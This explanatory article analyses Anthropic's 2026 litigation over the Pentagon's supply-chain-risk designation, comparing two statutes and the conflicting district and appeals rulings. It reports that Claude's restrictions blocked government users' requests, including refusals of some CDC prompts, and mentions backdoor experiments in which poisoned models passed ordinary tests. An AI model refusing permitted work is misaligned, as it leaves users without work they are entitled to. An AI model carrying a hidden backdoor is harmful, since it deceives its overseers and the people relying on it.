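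Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other. Agencies rarely have to defend a security assessment in court, with a written record that their opponent can read and answer.

### How the dispute began

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable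 enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

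### The claim about Chinese employees

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and written its risk assessment of the company. On 17 March he signed a declaration opposing Anthropic's request for an injunction. Among other things, he said that many Chinese nationals worked at Anthropic and that China's intelligence law, which obliges citizens to help its spy services, could bind them. He acknowledged a similar risk at other American AI laboratories, but said trust in their leaders offset it.

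That comparison weakens the claim about staff. If the other laboratories also employ Chinese nationals who are subject to the same Chinese law, employing them cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded Claude and kept its competitors. Only the difference in trust can explain it, so the argument depends on what Michael thought of Anthropic's leaders.

Hegseth's ultimatum suggests the same thing. He threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused his contract terms, but accepting them would not have changed which engineers it employed or the Chinese law that applied to them.

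Trust in a company's leaders is somewhat relevant to insider risk. The Pentagon cannot watch Anthropic's file logs, so it relies on the company to vet its staff, limit their access and report a breach. If Amodei had once concealed a theft, officials would have good reason to worry more about the company's staff. But the government's stated reasons for distrust were mainly Anthropic's contract terms, its public statements and an executive's question about a military operation. These are weak evidence about whether the company would catch an engineer copying model weights for the Chinese government.

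Trustworthy leaders offer limited protection, because a foreign intelligence service can coerce an engineer without their help, for example by threatening the engineer's parents. To show that Anthropic was more exposed than its competitors, Michael would have needed to compare how many people at each company could alter the models supplied to the military, and whether anyone checked their changes.

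### Anthropic's answer and the earlier vetting

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered the workforce claim in a sworn declaration. He said that Anthropic employees had gone through government clearance vetting and that, to his knowledge, no other AI company had used cleared staff to build its models for classified systems. Since only US citizens can normally hold a clearance, this is a good answer for those staff, but it is less complete for colleagues without clearances, who may have worked on the underlying technology or the training data.

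According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a post on the LessWrong forum, Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, stated under oath that the Pentagon had never told the company during the negotiations that it feared Anthropic might disrupt military operations. She also said that Anthropic had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" the department's lawful operational decisions.

The most thorough outside check of Anthropic's security came from DCSA, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency, which gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work in the cloud, and in July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic banned the two disputed uses throughout this period.

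The clearance does not establish whether Anthropic's Chinese engineers pose a security risk. DCSA's form on foreign ties covers non-citizens only if they are directors or executives, and a facility clearance is more about protecting classified information than about hidden flaws in a product. But Anthropic presumably employed Chinese nationals while DCSA was vetting it, and Lin found that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026.

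The Pentagon also had a preliminary due-diligence report on Anthropic from an outside vendor, dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Lin wrote that the report contained no evidence of the risks that supposedly led to the designation.

### Two laws with different tests

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws at once:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the threat | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
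| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the law protects | National-security computer systems | Information technology that agencies buy, and the data on it |
| Notice to the supplier | The law itself does not require advance notice | Required in advance, unless an urgent national-security interest justifies a delay |
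| Alternatives | The secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The agency head must make the same finding |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that can hear such a case |

Congress passed the first law after senators warned in 2010 that the global electronics industry left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The definition in the second law, from 2018, does not mention an adversary.

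An engineer who secretly worked for Chinese intelligence would fit both definitions. Under section 3252, the adversary would be the Chinese state, which could act through the engineer without Anthropic's knowledge. Under section 4713, the engineer would be "any person", and both sabotage and copying data would count. Well-supported evidence of such an engineer would therefore have fit section 3252 much better than a disagreement over contract terms did. The government's lawyers instead argued mostly that Anthropic itself might tamper with its models.

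### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin had temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused section 3252.

Lin called the government's record "slim". Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. Michael wrote that the risk had grown from "potentially manageable" to unacceptable as Anthropic insisted on its terms, sought an approval role in operations, became hostile in the press and questioned a military use of Claude. In the passage she quoted, he did not mention foreign staff among the reasons.

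The main technical concern in the memorandum was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. In his 17 March declaration, where he also raised the issue of the Chinese employees, Michael called such interference "reasonably likely". In a second declaration a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. Lin treated the change as evidence that the official reasons were a pretext.

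The concern about updates was more plausible. Anthropic said that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new model before using it, and the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. The government could have cited the backdoor experiments by Hu and colleagues, in which poisoned models passed ordinary tests, but those results would apply to any laboratory's models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so trust was the only factor specific to Anthropic.

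Lin did not accept that a supplier becomes a potential adversary by asking questions or refusing contract terms, even if officials trust it less as a result. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, had argued at the July hearing that a real saboteur would promise the Pentagon anything and then do the damage. His argument is sound counterintelligence reasoning, since an agent normally tries to avoid attention, but an angry supplier could still turn hostile later.

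The Pentagon had also not followed the required procedure. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael while he was negotiating the contract. He said a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI supply chain assessments, but the rules had not changed. An intelligence official might have reached the same conclusion, but would not have been assessing a company they were negotiating with. Hegseth also failed to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. One obvious measure was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

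Officials also acted as if they did not believe the assessment. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the NSA had begun using it. The government submitted no evidence explaining why it would seek such work from a suspected saboteur, though an agency may accept some risk to get an unusually capable tool.

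Courts usually defer to officials on national security because the officials may have secret information. Here the government had filed its entire administrative record on the public docket, so the record Lin reviewed contained no classified evidence. At the hearing, however, the government's lawyer withheld details of the military operation that an Anthropic executive had questioned.

### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

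On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk.

Katsas gave three reasons at the start of the opinion. First, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing some tasks. Second, those restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. Third, a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

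The majority's reading of the law made these facts much more important than they had been in California. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, analysed the decision in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Congress meant to guard against hostile states and other bad actors, and described itself as an American company "without ties to foreign adversaries". The majority replied that to "manipulate" a product means to control it skilfully, with or without a bad motive, so it was enough to look at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

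On this reading, the Pentagon had to show only that Anthropic's restrictions could interfere with its work, not that the company would turn to sabotage. In its best-documented example, Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Lin gave this incident little weight because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model and because Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. But if motive does not matter, blocking an urgent request by mistake can be as relevant as blocking it deliberately.

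The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon. It argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is a reasonable concern for a military buyer, but it is about dependence on a supplier and would be the same if every Anthropic employee were American.

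Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to CCIA, she concluded from the wording and history of section 4713 that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's definition would make a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA had reason to be alarmed by the ruling, since it had supported Anthropic in the case and its members sell to the government, but it quoted both sides' reasoning with page references.

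The two laws explain only part of the courts' disagreement. Lin found that the government had acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Katsas and Rao found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, a motive that would not violate the company's right to free speech. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, because nobody had shown that the matter was urgent. The appeals court found it sufficient that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards.

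On procedure, Lin relied partly on an August decision by the same appeals court about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court held that Hesai was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the Pentagon applied the label. This requirement is useful because a supplier may be able to correct a factual error. Lin thought that if Michael had asked, Anthropic could easily have corrected his belief that it had access to installed models.

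### What the courts did with the workforce claim

Lin's 59-page ruling never mentions Anthropic's foreign employees or China's intelligence law, though she cited both of Michael's declarations on other points, including the supposed approval role and the executive's question. She therefore neither relied on the workforce claim nor rejected it. Her reasoning still makes the claim harder to defend, because she looked for something that set Anthropic apart from other suppliers, and Michael had acknowledged that those suppliers had a similar problem.

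The government's lawyers seem to have made little of the claim about foreign staff at the 30 July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. According to Parloff (2026), Lin asked the government's lawyer, James Harlow, which "articulable facts" justified the distrust. Harlow cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses, the question about the military operation, concerns about its handling of classified details, its disclosure of the negotiations and an internal message hostile to the department's leaders. He later added the CDC incident. Parloff does not mention foreign staff, though he was typing as people spoke and may have missed something.

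None of the three reasons in the appeals court majority's opening summary concerns foreign staff. Katsas and Rao presented those reasons as the main support for the exclusion, but the summary does not establish that they considered and rejected the workforce claim. According to CCIA, Henderson's dissent was entirely about the meaning of "supply chain risk."

The Commerce Department's June 2026 export order briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing two models. That order was a separate matter and does not confirm what Michael told the court in March.

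### The state of the appeals

Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. Lin set aside the designation under section 3252, barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order and refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep excluding Anthropic under section 4713. Harlow had told Lin in July that the Pentagon expected to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September.

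The government had appealed Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. When she issued her final ruling in August, that appeal was on hold, at both sides' request, until the Washington court decided its case.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported the request along with other former national-security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according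 to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Those cases show that the court is willing to intervene, but they don't show how often it refuses such requests. If the court rehears the case, it could decide whether section 4713 requires a hostile motive. If it finds that the section does, evidence about foreign intelligence services, including any attempt to recruit Anthropic's staff, would matter much more to a future designation than it did to this one.
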